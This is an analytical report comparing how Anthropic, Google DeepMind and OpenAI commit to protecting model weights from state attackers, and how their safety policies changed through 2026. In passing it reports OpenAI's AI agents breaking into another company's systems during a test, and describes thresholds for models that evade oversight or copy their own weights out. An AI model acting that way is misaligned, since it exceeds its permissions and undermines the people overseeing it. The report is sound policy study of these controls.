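Even for automated R&D, the two commitments leave out an important case. If Anthropic and a competitor with poor security reach the threshold in the same month, Anthropic does not have to delay, because it is not in the lead and its competitors do not all have strong safety measures. This omission is deliberate, since Anthropic says it rewrote the policy to deal with a race against a less careful company.

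If all its competitors have strong measures, Anthropic is obliged to match their overall performance. That need not mean SL4, since a competitor might make a convincing argument with less security and more of something else. Anthropic also concedes that it often won't have enough information to tell whether one of these situations applies. Security is especially hard to judge from outside, because publishing details of a company's defences helps attackers.

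In version 3.1, Anthropic added a statement that it can still pause when it has no obligation to. In version 3.4, it says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases to make its models safer.

### Anthropic's reasons

The policy gives one main reason, a collective action problem. Anthropic argues that the danger to society depends on what all developers do, so a company that stops to improve its safeguards may leave the world less safe if others carry on without doing the same. The developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the more careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

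In a post published the same day as version 3.0, Anthropic explained what had gone wrong with its original plan. In 2023 it had expected that some of the higher safeguards would be difficult or impossible for one company to achieve alone, but it had hoped that by the time models needed them, the dangers would be obvious and governments would help.

Anthropic gave three causes for the failure of that plan, the first being that its thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests it could run, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Anthropic could add safeguards to its own models because of this uncertainty, but it had a weak case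 for asking governments and competitors to do the same.

The second cause was that governments had come to favour competitiveness and growth over safety rules. Finally, Anthropic thought it would be very hard to meet the highest requirements alone. For example, it cited RAND's judgement that SL5 was not currently possible and would probably require help from the national security community. However, Anthropic went on to recommend SL4.

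Anthropic said it could have solved its problem by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 to make compliance easy, but that this would have defeated the purpose of the policy. It preferred to restructure the policy before its models reached those levels.

Another appendix explains why Anthropic stopped organising the policy around ASLs. The company still uses the term for protections that already exist, such as ASL-3. For future models, Anthropic found a specific list of controls "overly rigid" and preferred to describe the argument a developer should make and the attackers that argument should address.

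The rigidity of detailed lists is a good reason not to fix every control years ahead, but it does not explain why the standard stopped being a requirement. Anthropic had already moved away from such lists in version 2.0, when it rewrote the ASL-3 requirements around outcomes. It could have kept a binding duty to show that states could not steal its weights and chosen the controls later. It dropped the requirement because of its arguments about competitors and feasibility.

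### What Anthropic gave up

In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Williams and Freund emphasise that Anthropic did not lower any existing mitigation. ASL-3 remained in place, and Anthropic committed to keeping it regardless of its competitors. The February 2026 change weakened only its commitments to stronger future measures, but these included protection against state attackers.

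The old commitment was also weaker than it looked, because Anthropic could already lower its safeguards if competitors lacked equivalent ones. Williams and Freund see the starting point as the main difference. Anthropic used to start from a high standard that it could lower if others fell short, and it now starts from a lower one that it will raise if others do well or if it has a clear lead. This matters a good deal because Anthropic expects that it often won't know what competitors are doing, and in those cases the high standard no longer stays in force.

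The most criticized change was removing the earlier commitment to pause if safeguards were inadequate. Williams and Freund report that Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, said its biggest change was the move away from "implied unilateral commitments" to pause. Others think the old commitment was more than implied.

Williams and Freund's first reaction was rather negative. They worried that without the commitment Anthropic was more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, since doing so would no longer damage its reputation as much. A pause would also have credibly warned the public and might have prompted governments to act. They did not expect a Risk Report to have the same effect if Anthropic called the risk unacceptable but released the model anyway.

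They nevertheless came to see the update more favourably, partly because they had never thought a pause likely. They thought Anthropic had three options. It could keep the commitment and pause, which would let competitors overtake it. It could keep the commitment and use the exception, which would tempt it to understate how much risk it was adding. Or it could drop the commitment openly and introduce other measures, which they considered best. Under the old policy, Anthropic also had a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because the admission would trigger costly safeguards or a pause.

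This defence is a persuasive argument against promises that a company will not keep, but it does not show that Anthropic had to choose between a promise to pause and no firm promise on stronger security. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could have committed to minimum staffing or investment for its roadmap goals. A commitment to spend on security would not have depended on competitors or required Anthropic to achieve anything that RAND considers impossible. Williams and Freund also argue that if only regulation can solve the collective action problem, Anthropic should be campaigning harder for regulation than it has.

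The blogger thezvi was harsher, concluding that Anthropic now had almost no meaningful commitments about which models it releases. He objected that the company promises to make a good argument and then decides for itself whether the argument is good. He thought the commitments that mattered most were the Risk Reports, the roadmap, and the requirement that senior figures give approval before major advances in capability.

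The approval and publication rules make it harder for Anthropic to go ahead quietly with a research-automating model without SL4, though they don't make the weights harder to steal. If Anthropic's case for going ahead rested largely on competitors being no safer, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust would both have to explicitly approve the Risk Report. If Anthropic also judged the industry-wide risk to be high, it would have to publish a comparison with its competitors and an account of its efforts to promote regulation.

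### Progress on the security goals

Williams and Freund think the roadmap partly makes up for the weaker commitments, because its goals are more concrete than ASL-4 was. Anthropic has updated the goals several times, but its *Previous goals* (2026) preserves the earlier wording, so readers can compare the results with the original aims.

| Security goal | Target date | Position on October 19, 2026 |
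|---|---|---|
| Choose and begin one to three "moonshot" projects | April 1, 2026 | Met, with two projects |
| Prototype of working under extreme security, starting with an inventory of needs, costs and timelines | May 15, later September 30, 2026 | "Broadly achieved", by Anthropic's own assessment |
| Prototype for proving which weights produced an output | September 30, 2026 | Achieved, by Anthropic's own assessment |
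| "Leveling up across the board" | July 1, 2027 | Open |

The first project bears most directly on theft by states. Anthropic planned to simulate, on a very small scale, isolated networks, tightly limited remote connections and matching physical security, and to measure the effect on productivity. In May, it postponed the first phase by four and a half months to move staff and resources to the broader "leveling up" work. It added that early discussions had made it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, the period in which powerful AI might arrive. This doubt concerned the top of RAND's scale, SL5, which includes a network with no outside connection.

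By October, Anthropic was more positive. It had built prototype environments, was running workloads in them to test how much they reduced productivity, and had begun adding some of the necessary controls to its real systems. It also planned to run some models for users in isolated environments soon. However, it had not focused on the matching physical security, and it gave no figures for cost or time in its update. Its claim to have achieved the "substantive components" is so far fair but generous.

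The second project checks that a model's outputs come from a particular set of weights, so that Anthropic would notice if an attacker had secretly altered or replaced the model. The prototype runs on production systems, and the internal traffic signing introduced with it has already caught one harmless fault. The project is useful against sabotage by a state, but it would not stop anyone from copying the weights.

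Anthropic then removed both projects from the roadmap without setting a new moonshot goal. The current roadmap (Anthropic, 2026) has one goal left under the heading of security, which is to complete a "strong majority" of a list of improvements by July 2027. Anthropic recently added the physical security of data centres to this goal because it is building more of its own. It also has a separate goal of comprehensively monitoring its internal AI development by January 2027, which should make theft by insiders easier to detect.

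Anthropic thinks that its systems could plausibly automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. It expects to have met most of its goals by then, but the target date for its main security goal is several months later. If both estimates are right, the first models for which Anthropic recommends SL4 will arrive before it has finished its security programme, and that programme does not promise SL4.

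### What Anthropic reports about theft and the thresholds

The new policy requires Anthropic to discuss in each Risk Report whether it has crossed its thresholds and, where relevant, whether it meets the recommended standards. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.6, its best model at the time, was far from fully automating R&D and could not yet give well-resourced groups significant help with novel weapons. Anthropic rated the risk from automated R&D as "very low" and the risk from novel weapons as low but with substantial uncertainty. On these findings, neither of the SL4 recommendations applied yet.

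In the summary of that report, Anthropic lists controls against weight theft among its ASL-3 protections but does not claim they would stop a state. Its roadmap describes its models as "highly protected against most attackers' attempts" at theft, and adds that Anthropic cannot guarantee a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers. "Most attackers" is consistent with the aim of ASL-3 and does not rule out theft by the best-resourced states.

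In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, criticised Anthropic's use of a survey about how people used the model. METR found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of problems including its sample size and the framing of its questions. This weakens one part of the case that the risk was very low, but it does not show that Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold.

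The second report, published on August 14, was 186 pages long, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). It covered Model 2, an unreleased system more capable than any model Anthropic had described before. Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, up from 50.3% for the earlier Mythos 5 (thezvi, *Anthropic Risk Report*, 2026).

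By then Anthropic was finding the threshold harder to judge. AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, and its clearest tests no longer registered improvements, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic rated the risk from automated R&D "low", but with noticeably less conviction than before, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). It also still rated the risk from novel weapons "low", with substantial uncertainty.

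Anthropic rates the risk that remains after its safeguards, so a model could in principle cross a threshold and still receive a low rating. The finding about the threshold matters more for security against states, because it determines whether the SL4 recommendation applies.

Outsiders also have limited ways to check how secure the weights are, because Anthropic may redact details that would help an attacker. It must get a full external review only if a report covers a model past the automated R&D threshold and the redactions prevent readers from judging the report's conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review earlier, including one of only certain sections, but Anthropic does not have to publish the result.

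## What does Google DeepMind recommend against state attackers, and does it bind itself to it?

Google DeepMind recommended SL4 to the whole industry in February 2025, a year before Anthropic did. It recommends SL4 for only one capability, the full automation of AI research, and has never recommended SL5. It has not committed to reaching SL4 itself. Since September 2025, its policy has allowed it to continue with a model that has crossed a threshold if it considers the model's security adequate, for example because competitors protect similar models no better.

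### The security level at each threshold

In late July 2026, Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page listed four versions of the Frontier Safety Framework, the newest being 3.1. The table shows which security level the company attached in each version to its capability thresholds, which it calls Critical Capability Levels (CCLs).

| Danger | 1.0 (May 2024) | 2.0 (February 2025) | 3.0 (September 2025) | 3.1 (April 2026) |
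|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | None assigned (biological only) | SL2 | SL2 | SL2+ |
| Cyberattacks | None assigned | SL2 | SL2 | SL2+ |
| Harmful manipulation | No CCL | No CCL | SL2 | SL2+ |
| Faster AI research | None assigned | SL3 | SL3 | SL3 |
| Automated AI research | None assigned | SL4 | SL4 | SL4 |
| Models undermining human control | No CCL | None assigned | None assigned | Now a lower-tier threshold, none assigned |

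In version 1.0, Google DeepMind described five security levels of its own, numbered 0 to 4. It roughly equated level 3 with RAND's fourth level and level 4 with RAND's fifth. At level 3, developers with direct access to the weights would have to use hardened workstations that log their activity. At level 4, people would generally have no access to the weights, even when acting together, and the most valuable models would run on dedicated hardware with confidential computing.

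Google DeepMind did not assign any of these levels to a CCL, but planned to do so as it came to understand the risks better. Its engineers therefore knew which measures to work towards, but not when they had to be in place. Anthropic had the opposite problem in 2025, because it had published thresholds for ASL-4 but not the measures.

Version 1.0 was also the firmest about what would happen if security was not ready in time. If a model set off the early-warning tests before security was ready, Google DeepMind would put development or deployment on hold, or take other steps such as running more precise tests, to ensure that no model reached a CCL "without appropriate security mitigations". In version 2.0, Google DeepMind wrote only that its response "may involve" a hold. Versions 3.0 and 3.1 omit the hold and instead list conditions under which the company considers the risk of continuing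 acceptable. This implies, but does not explicitly state, that a model failing those conditions should not go ahead.

Version 2.0 replaced the company's own levels with RAND's and assigned them to CCLs for the first time. It also dropped the rough equivalent of SL5. Google DeepMind specified that it was adopting RAND's security principles but not the accompanying lists of measures. Good techniques will change, but adopting only the principles leaves outsiders with no list to check the company against. For SL4, a footnote in version 3.1 lists measures that the level "may include", such as isolating the weights, improving data centre security and reducing the number of ways in.

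Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced version 3.0 as the company's "most comprehensive approach yet" to severe risks. The company kept the same security levels for the existing dangers but reworded both research thresholds, which affects when the two highest levels apply.

In version 2.0, the SL3 recommendation covered a model that "can or has been used" to speed up AI progress substantially, for example to twice the rate of 2020–2024. In version 3.0, Google DeepMind removed the figure and kept only "has been used". A model that could speed up AI progress now falls below the threshold until it has done so, even though a thief could benefit from the capability before then. But the company sets alert thresholds slightly below its CCLs, which should give it some warning.

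The SL4 recommendation originally applied to a model that could automate all of AI research and development at a competitive cost. Since version 3.0, it has applied to a model that can do the work of any Google team focused on improving AI capabilities, at about the same total cost as the people. Anthropic's comparable definition allows the model to cost up to about five times as much as the company's researchers, so a model that could do everyone's work at three times the cost would meet only Anthropic's definition.

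### Why most thresholds stop short of states

Google DeepMind explains each recommendation, mostly by weighing who might steal the model and what they could do with it against how much security would hinder innovation. For weapons, it argues in version 3.1 that a leak could be highly damaging because some attacks are hard to defend against. But it thinks the people who would gain most from the model, those with low to medium resources, probably couldn't carry out a theft at RAND's OC3 level. This assumes that the thief and the user are the same, but a more capable group could steal the weights and publish them.

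The argument also leaves out weapon-makers with more resources. Version 1.0 had a CCL for models that could significantly help people with PhDs or greater expertise develop novel biological threats. Google DeepMind dropped it in version 2.0, and no later version has an equivalent. Anthropic recommends roughly SL4 for its novel weapons threshold, so the two companies' recommendations differ partly because Google DeepMind no longer has a separate threshold for this danger.

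Google DeepMind clearly chose to leave states out of its recommendation for cyberattacks. In version 3.0, it acknowledged that well-resourced state actors might be interested in a model that could greatly assist an attack. It still recommended SL2, because it expected automated defences and changes in society to limit the damage after a theft. It therefore considered higher security, with its "resulting costs to innovation", probably not warranted. Version 3.1 repeats this reasoning, which depends on defenders getting similar tools and using them at least as quickly as the thief, but a state that stole the weights unnoticed would have a head start.

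The company is more worried about models that speed up AI research, because a thief could use one to develop other dangerous capabilities. It recommends only SL3 for the lower research threshold, partly because it expects the speedup to come from whole systems of models built into researchers' work. The weights would be less useful without the rest of the system.

For models that reach full automation, Google DeepMind recommends "exceptional security" despite possibly substantial costs to innovation. It warns that anyone with such a model and enough computing power could soon reach far more powerful capabilities, which could be catastrophic if nobody had an effective defence. States are among the thieves most likely to have that computing power, yet even SL4 would leave the model exposed to a state's top-priority operation.

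Google DeepMind's individual recommendations rest on a general case for proportionate security. In version 1.0, the company called it crucial to balance reducing risk against "fostering access and innovation". In versions 3.0 and 3.1, it writes that a safeguard should be in proportion to the expected impact of the model's risk. The principle is sensible, since restricting access to weights slows down the people who work with them, and the strictest measures would be wasted on a model that no state wants. But none of the four versions contains an estimate of how much money or research time a security level would take. Without one, readers cannot check whether the company's balance is right, particularly for cyberattacks, where it accepts that states may be interested.

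### What version 3.1 tightened

In April 2026, the company raised all three misuse CCLs from SL2 to SL2+, its tier for insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. Google DeepMind gives these examples of the extra measures:

- dedicated teams for insider risk, and background and identity checks for staff with sensitive access;
- reviews of training data for signs of tampering, and isolated environments for processing untrusted inputs;
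- test attacks that simulate well-resourced adversaries, active searches for intruders, and a team that can respond at any hour.

The measures against insiders at SL2+ are mostly background checks and monitoring. Only the company's description of SL3 includes measures to prevent one person from gaining access alone, so at SL2+ an employee who passed the background check might still be able to reach the weights without a colleague's approval. Even so, the change went in the opposite direction from Anthropic's narrowing of ASL-3 in May 2025.

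SL2+ might also offer some protection against states. The test attacks should simulate adversaries including "advanced persistent threat" groups, which break into a network and stay there, often on behalf of a government. But the company does not claim that SL2+ would stop states.

Google DeepMind changed its recommendation but not the explanations in the table. For weapons, it still argues that the most likely users are not an OC3-level threat, although SL2+ is aimed largely at OC3 attackers. That argument supported SL2, and the company has not explained why it now recommends SL2+. It did broaden the purpose of security from preventing theft of the weights to also preventing unauthorised changes to them.

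Version 3.1 also introduced Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs), which sit below the CCLs and cover harm that is "significant" but not "severe". One TCL is for weapons. The other is for models that understand their situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that the company cannot rule out that they would significantly undermine human control. Earlier versions contained a nearly identical threshold, but in version 3.0 it was only illustrative and had no rules for deciding whether the risk was acceptable. Now a model that reaches it must undergo regular risk assessments. Security also matters for this risk, because a model might try to copy its own weights out of the company.

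The TCLs make the company review its security earlier, but it has not attached a security level to either one. It only has to judge that its existing security is adequate. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, written by a member of GovAI's team in a personal capacity, welcomed the earlier reviews but complained that the policy does not explain the difference between significant and severe harm.

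That analysis also says the company commits to a higher security standard for misuse, but "commits" is too strong. The relevant column of the company's table is still labeled a recommendation, and the company defines each entry as the minimum level the field should apply.

### What happened to "may depend"

In version 2.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind argued that some safeguards benefit society much less if only one company adopts them. It therefore presented them as recommendations for the industry collectively, and added that its own adoption of the framework's protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". On a plain reading, this condition covered the framework's protocols in general, including the misuse safeguards and the tests for dangerous capabilities as well as SL4.

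The condition was also too vague for a reader in 2025 to tell whether the company considered itself bound. The company did not name the other organisations, explain how similar their protocols had to be, or say who would decide. Its use of "may" also left open whether it would follow the framework if others did not. Anthropic's 2026 policy is also conditional, but it describes the situations in which Anthropic would have to do more.

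In version 3.0, Google DeepMind deleted the "may depend" clause and the sentence that described the safeguards as recommendations for the industry. It also changed its description of the framework from "recommended approach" to "approach". Taken alone, these edits suggest a firmer commitment.

Versions 3.0 and 3.1 keep the argument behind the clause, which is that adopting these safeguards would effectively protect society only if all relevant organisations provided similar protection. In the SL4 entry, the company also still says that the frontier AI field "as a whole" must take on this level of security.

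Version 3.0 also added a way for competitors' behaviour to lower the requirement. Under its rules for accepting risk, a model that has reached a CCL can proceed if its weights have the recommended security, or if Google DeepMind decides that the security is otherwise adequate. For example, it could decide this if the security would "match or exceed" that of other models with similar capabilities, or if it judges that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks.

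Suppose Google DeepMind and a competitor each have a model that can automate AI research, and both protect it at SL3. Google DeepMind could decide that SL3 is adequate because it matches the competitor's security, and continue without SL4. This decision would comply with version 3.0 of the framework, whereas under version 2.0 Google DeepMind might have justified it by citing the condition on its adoption of the framework. If Google DeepMind were the first to build such a model, it would have no competitor to match, but the rule is open-ended, so it could still find another reason to call its security adequate.

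A second change made the comparison easier to satisfy. In version 2.0, the company said it might adjust a recommended level if other widely available models had much the same capabilities and had not demonstrably contributed to severe risks. Since version 3.0, its example has been a model whose capabilities are similar to those of publicly available models with weaker security. The example does not mention whether those models have contributed to severe risks.

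Google DeepMind's obligation did become firmer in some ways. The company no longer suggests that it might set the whole framework aside, and the security condition now applies to further development as well as release. It presented its conditions for accepting risk as examples in version 3.0 but removed the words "for example" in version 3.1, so the list looks more like a rule. But the framework still has an exception for security that the company considers adequate, which is broad enough that SL4 remains a recommendation.

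Version 3.1 adds a reason to doubt that SL4 would be ready in time. Google DeepMind writes that it cannot always anticipate which safeguards future models will need, so it may decide on specific measures only when a model reaches a threshold. Waiting until then is practical for a filter that engineers can adjust in days, but much less so for security against states, which Anthropic expected in 2023 to need several years of planning.

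Much depends on what the company considers adequate, so it matters who decides. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind named three internal councils that might review its response when a model set off an alert. In version 3.1, it refers to an "appropriate governance function" and describes its governance in a single short paragraph. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises this paragraph for leaving out who can block a deployment and what happens when internal teams disagree. It also objects that the policy relies on internal judgement and makes no specific commitment about when to involve outside experts. These gaps are particularly serious for security because outsiders can rarely inspect it.

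### What the company has reported about Gemini 4 Argon

In October 2026, Google DeepMind published the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* on its new leading model. According to the summary quoted by thezvi, the company found a "significant step up" in dangerous capabilities over earlier Gemini models. It could not rule out that Argon, without safeguards, was approaching the CCLs for cyberattacks and for biological weapons information, or the TCL for evading oversight.

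Google DeepMind recommends SL2+ for models that reach a CCL. It said only that it could not rule out that Argon was close to one, which does not by itself trigger the recommendation. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy would have required the company to treat such a model as past the threshold. Google DeepMind's policy does provide for applying safeguards early "where appropriate".

The company reported that it had put safeguards in place in response to Argon's capabilities. The report's chapter on safety and security mitigations covers training, filters during use, monitoring and account enforcement after launch, control of the model's behaviour, and a trusted-access programme. These mainly address misuse of the company's service or misbehaviour by the model, and would do little to prevent theft. thezvi wanted more detail but found the account vague, which he attributed to trade secrets.

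Neither the chapter's headings nor the quoted summary gives a security level for Argon's weights, so readers cannot match the reported findings to the security that followed. This omission is not evidence of poor security, since the company writes in its policy that its protection may commonly exceed the recommended minimum.

The findings on AI research matter most for protection against states, because only the research thresholds call for more than SL2+. Google DeepMind reported "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development, and found that AI was automating some parts of the work but people remained involved. On those findings, Argon has reached neither the SL3 nor the SL4 threshold, so the company has not yet had to choose between meeting its own SL4 recommendation and declaring weaker security adequate.

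thezvi considered the practical decisions of the three leading companies reasonable so far, but observed that "no one is willing to commit to anything". If Google DeepMind did rely on its exception for a model that automates research, version 3.1 would not oblige it to tell the public. It aims to inform governments when a model past a CCL poses an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety, but the company itself would judge whether the risk met that description.

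## What happened when an OpenAI model reached the level whose safeguards had not been specified?

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was still developing, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI's policy required it to halt development at that level until it had specified the necessary safeguards and security controls. It paused part of the work on Astra, introduced stricter controls and began releasing the model less than four weeks later. Most of the controls were meant to keep the model from acting without permission or to keep customers from misusing it. OpenAI said little about protecting the model's weights from theft and did not say which attackers it wanted to protect them from.

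### Security in the 2023 framework

In its first scaling policy, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI graded the risk from each model as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and the model's ability to act on its own. OpenAI scored each model twice in each area, once without safeguards and once with them.

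OpenAI would release a model only if its score with safeguards was medium or below, and develop it further only if that score was high or below. For security, OpenAI used the score without safeguards, which makes sense because a thief can remove the safeguards from a stolen copy.

OpenAI promised that once a model scored high, it would have security designed to prevent theft of the weights. This might mean limiting access to a short list of named people, running the model only in restricted environments and giving information security higher priority. OpenAI's own security team would decide what was needed and assess the result.

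OpenAI called for the same kind of security for critical models as for high ones, and wrote only that it would be "appropriately tailored" to models at either level. It was stricter about timing. If it forecast that a model would become critical, it committed to having enough safeguards ready by then to bring the risk back down to high. If those safeguards weren't ready, only work that improved safety could continue. Because hardening security takes time, OpenAI planned to forecast dangerous capabilities so that it could start early.

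Under one definition, a model was critical if it could copy itself out of the company "under current prevailing security", so OpenAI could have kept a model below that threshold by improving its defences. OpenAI dropped this definition in the next version.

### What version 2 left open

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated April 15, 2025, kept only the two upper levels, High and Critical. High capabilities significantly increase existing risks of severe harm, while Critical capabilities create new kinds of threat. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

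| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Helps people with basic training make known weapons | Enables an expert to create a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human help |
| Cyberattacks | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack given only a broad goal |
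| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Outperforms human AI researchers, or makes progress five times as fast as in 2024 for several months |
| Security required | A list of practices | Not specified |

OpenAI requires the High security practices while a model is still in development. They include threat modelling, network segmentation, access limited to those who need it, multifactor authentication, supplier vetting, round-the-clock incident response, test attacks and outside audits. The list is sensible but general, and does not mention model weights. OpenAI aligns the practices with established standards such as ISO 27001 and FedRAMP, the US government's security programme for cloud services.

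The instruction for Critical models is nearly the same in all three areas. OpenAI is to "halt further development" until it has worked out which safeguards and security controls would be good enough. It also has to have those measures working, because the policy elsewhere requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development. OpenAI did not promise to publish the specification, but it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical.

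OpenAI left this standard undefined but explicitly required a stop. Readers of version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy had to infer the equivalent rule for ASL-4.

The security section of OpenAI's 2023 framework does not specify which attackers the company should be able to stop. Version 2 mentions only "external and internal adversaries", which could mean anyone from an amateur hacker to a foreign intelligence service. OpenAI was more specific about who might misuse its products. For example, its High threshold for weapons concerns novices and attacks by non-state groups.

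### The clause on rivals

Version 2 allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another company develops or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI's reasoning is that such a model could raise the risk to the world so much that OpenAI's own safeguards would make less difference. It must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It can then change its safeguards in the area concerned, but only if it

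- judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- publicly acknowledges the change; and
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the other company's, and shares information to support this claim.

OpenAI therefore starts with its full requirements and can lower them, while Anthropic's 2026 policy starts with lower requirements and raises them in certain situations. OpenAI's conditions are also stricter than Google DeepMind's rule, under which matching a competitor's security can be enough and the company does not have to announce its decision.

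The conditions are harder to apply to security than to refusals or filters, which outsiders can test by using the product. OpenAI would struggle to confirm how well a rival guards its weights, or to prove that it guards its own better without revealing something useful to attackers. It could also guard its weights better than a careless rival and still guard them poorly. The requirement not to increase overall risk gives more protection, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met that requirement.

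Competitors can also affect OpenAI's decisions in a less visible way. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. The three conditions do not apply to this judgement. The group then makes a recommendation to the chief executive or their designee, who makes the final decision and can act without the group. A board committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them.

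### How OpenAI and its critics described version 2

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented the two thresholds as clear levels "that map to specific operational commitments". It said that Critical models would need safeguards during development. It did not say that OpenAI had yet to specify those safeguards, or that the company would halt development until it had. Both points were in the policy itself.

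In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Zach Stein-Perlman, a critic of AI companies' safety policies, wrote that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities, though he thought the framework's new structure was more sensible than the old one. He also thought the security practices for High capabilities were too general for anyone to judge how secure the company would be.

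He wanted OpenAI to explain, as Anthropic had, which attackers it did and did not plan to withstand. He also asked for a plan that would at least give OpenAI the option of reaching SL5, and for evidence that outsiders could use, such as the results of test attacks and reports of security incidents. His suggestions included making it very hard even for staff to download the weights.

Stein-Perlman approved of the clause on rivals. He did not trust OpenAI to keep its safeguards stronger than a competitor's, but thought a promise to say so publicly was better than nothing. He also thought the clause might make it easier for OpenAI to admit that its safeguards were inadequate.

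thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, called the revision "a rather large retreat on the commitments" because OpenAI had replaced its simple limits on release and development with safeguards for each risk. He conceded that this made little practical difference for High models, since under both versions OpenAI could release them once its safeguards had reduced the risk. On security, he argued that OpenAI should adopt most or all of the listed practices before a model existed for anyone to steal.

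### A second framework in May 2026

In May 2026, OpenAI published another policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its obligations under California's law on frontier AI and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. OpenAI said it would keep using the Preparedness Framework for its own approach to the most serious risks, including where that approach went further than the law.

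The new policy sorts most risks into three tiers. The top tier for cyberattacks has almost the same wording as the Critical threshold in version 2, and the top tier for weapons closely follows the biological and chemical threshold. OpenAI could have specified the missing safeguards in this policy, about three months before the finding on Astra. Instead, it wrote that it would tailor safeguards to each model, and it allowed development to continue if it considered the remaining risk acceptable. The policy does not repeat the instruction to halt.

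The security section has a single list of example measures for all the models it covers. These are more specific about weights than version 2:

- OpenAI encrypts unreleased weights both in storage and when it moves them.
- Access can require approval from several people, and the company keeps detailed logs.
- Only authorised staff can reach the weights through internal software, which limits the rate of access.
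- Models run in sandboxes, closed-off computing environments, with outgoing connections restricted by default.

Some of these measures resemble those at RAND's SL3. OpenAI lists insiders as a threat but does not say which outside attackers the measures should stop, and it does not increase security at the top tier. A company could apply every measure on the list to a Critical model and still lack the separate standard that version 2 called for.

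### From the first warning to release

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into another company's systems during a cybersecurity test. Astra was not involved. OpenAI paused all work on its research clusters that let its leading models run code or use tools with internet access, then allowed tasks to resume one at a time. It also began drafting stricter requirements for its research systems.

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. It paused internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements. It also said it was introducing isolated test environments, tighter limits on networks and tools, more monitoring, and "enhanced model weight protections and encryption".

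OpenAI gave more detail on August 18 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Some Astra training and evaluation met the strictest requirements, but a significant number of tasks were still on hold. OpenAI had also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. The company said the work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

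OpenAI also said that it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios) and *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) both described this as a rewrite already under way. Axios added that most of the document dated back to 2023. The basic idea behind the Critical cyber threshold does date from then, but OpenAI changed its wording in 2025. The original required a model to find exploitable flaws "across all software projects", while version 2 requires it to find them only in "many" well-defended critical systems, so Astra may have reached the threshold earlier than it would have under the 2023 text.

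On August 28, OpenAI restarted the large training run for future versions of Astra. Four days later, OpenAI named Astra its first Critical model in *Path to Astra* (2026). In tests led by experts, Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a web file. It had also gone from an ordinary user account to full control of a well-defended operating system.

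In the same post, OpenAI said its safeguards reduced the risk enough to release Astra. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that the release began on September 3 with a limited set of organisations and that paying ChatGPT customers would get access "in the coming days". OpenAI at first limited the most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the company acknowledged this would also prevent some legitimate defensive work.

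### Whether the new controls address theft

OpenAI worked out some of the controls in response to the July incident and added others after the finding on Astra.

| Control | When OpenAI set or announced it | Main purpose | Value against theft of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger sandboxes and isolation from the internet | Defined between the July incident and August 18 | Containing models and untrusted code | Indirect, by making it harder to copy data out |
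| Fewer shared services and permanent access rights, better security logs | Described August 18 | Hardening research systems | Some, against intruders |
| Extra encryption and access controls for weights | Announced August 7, described again at release | Protecting the weights | Direct, but against unnamed attackers |
| Monitoring whenever Astra uses tools | Added after the August 7 finding | Catching unauthorised actions by the model | Little |
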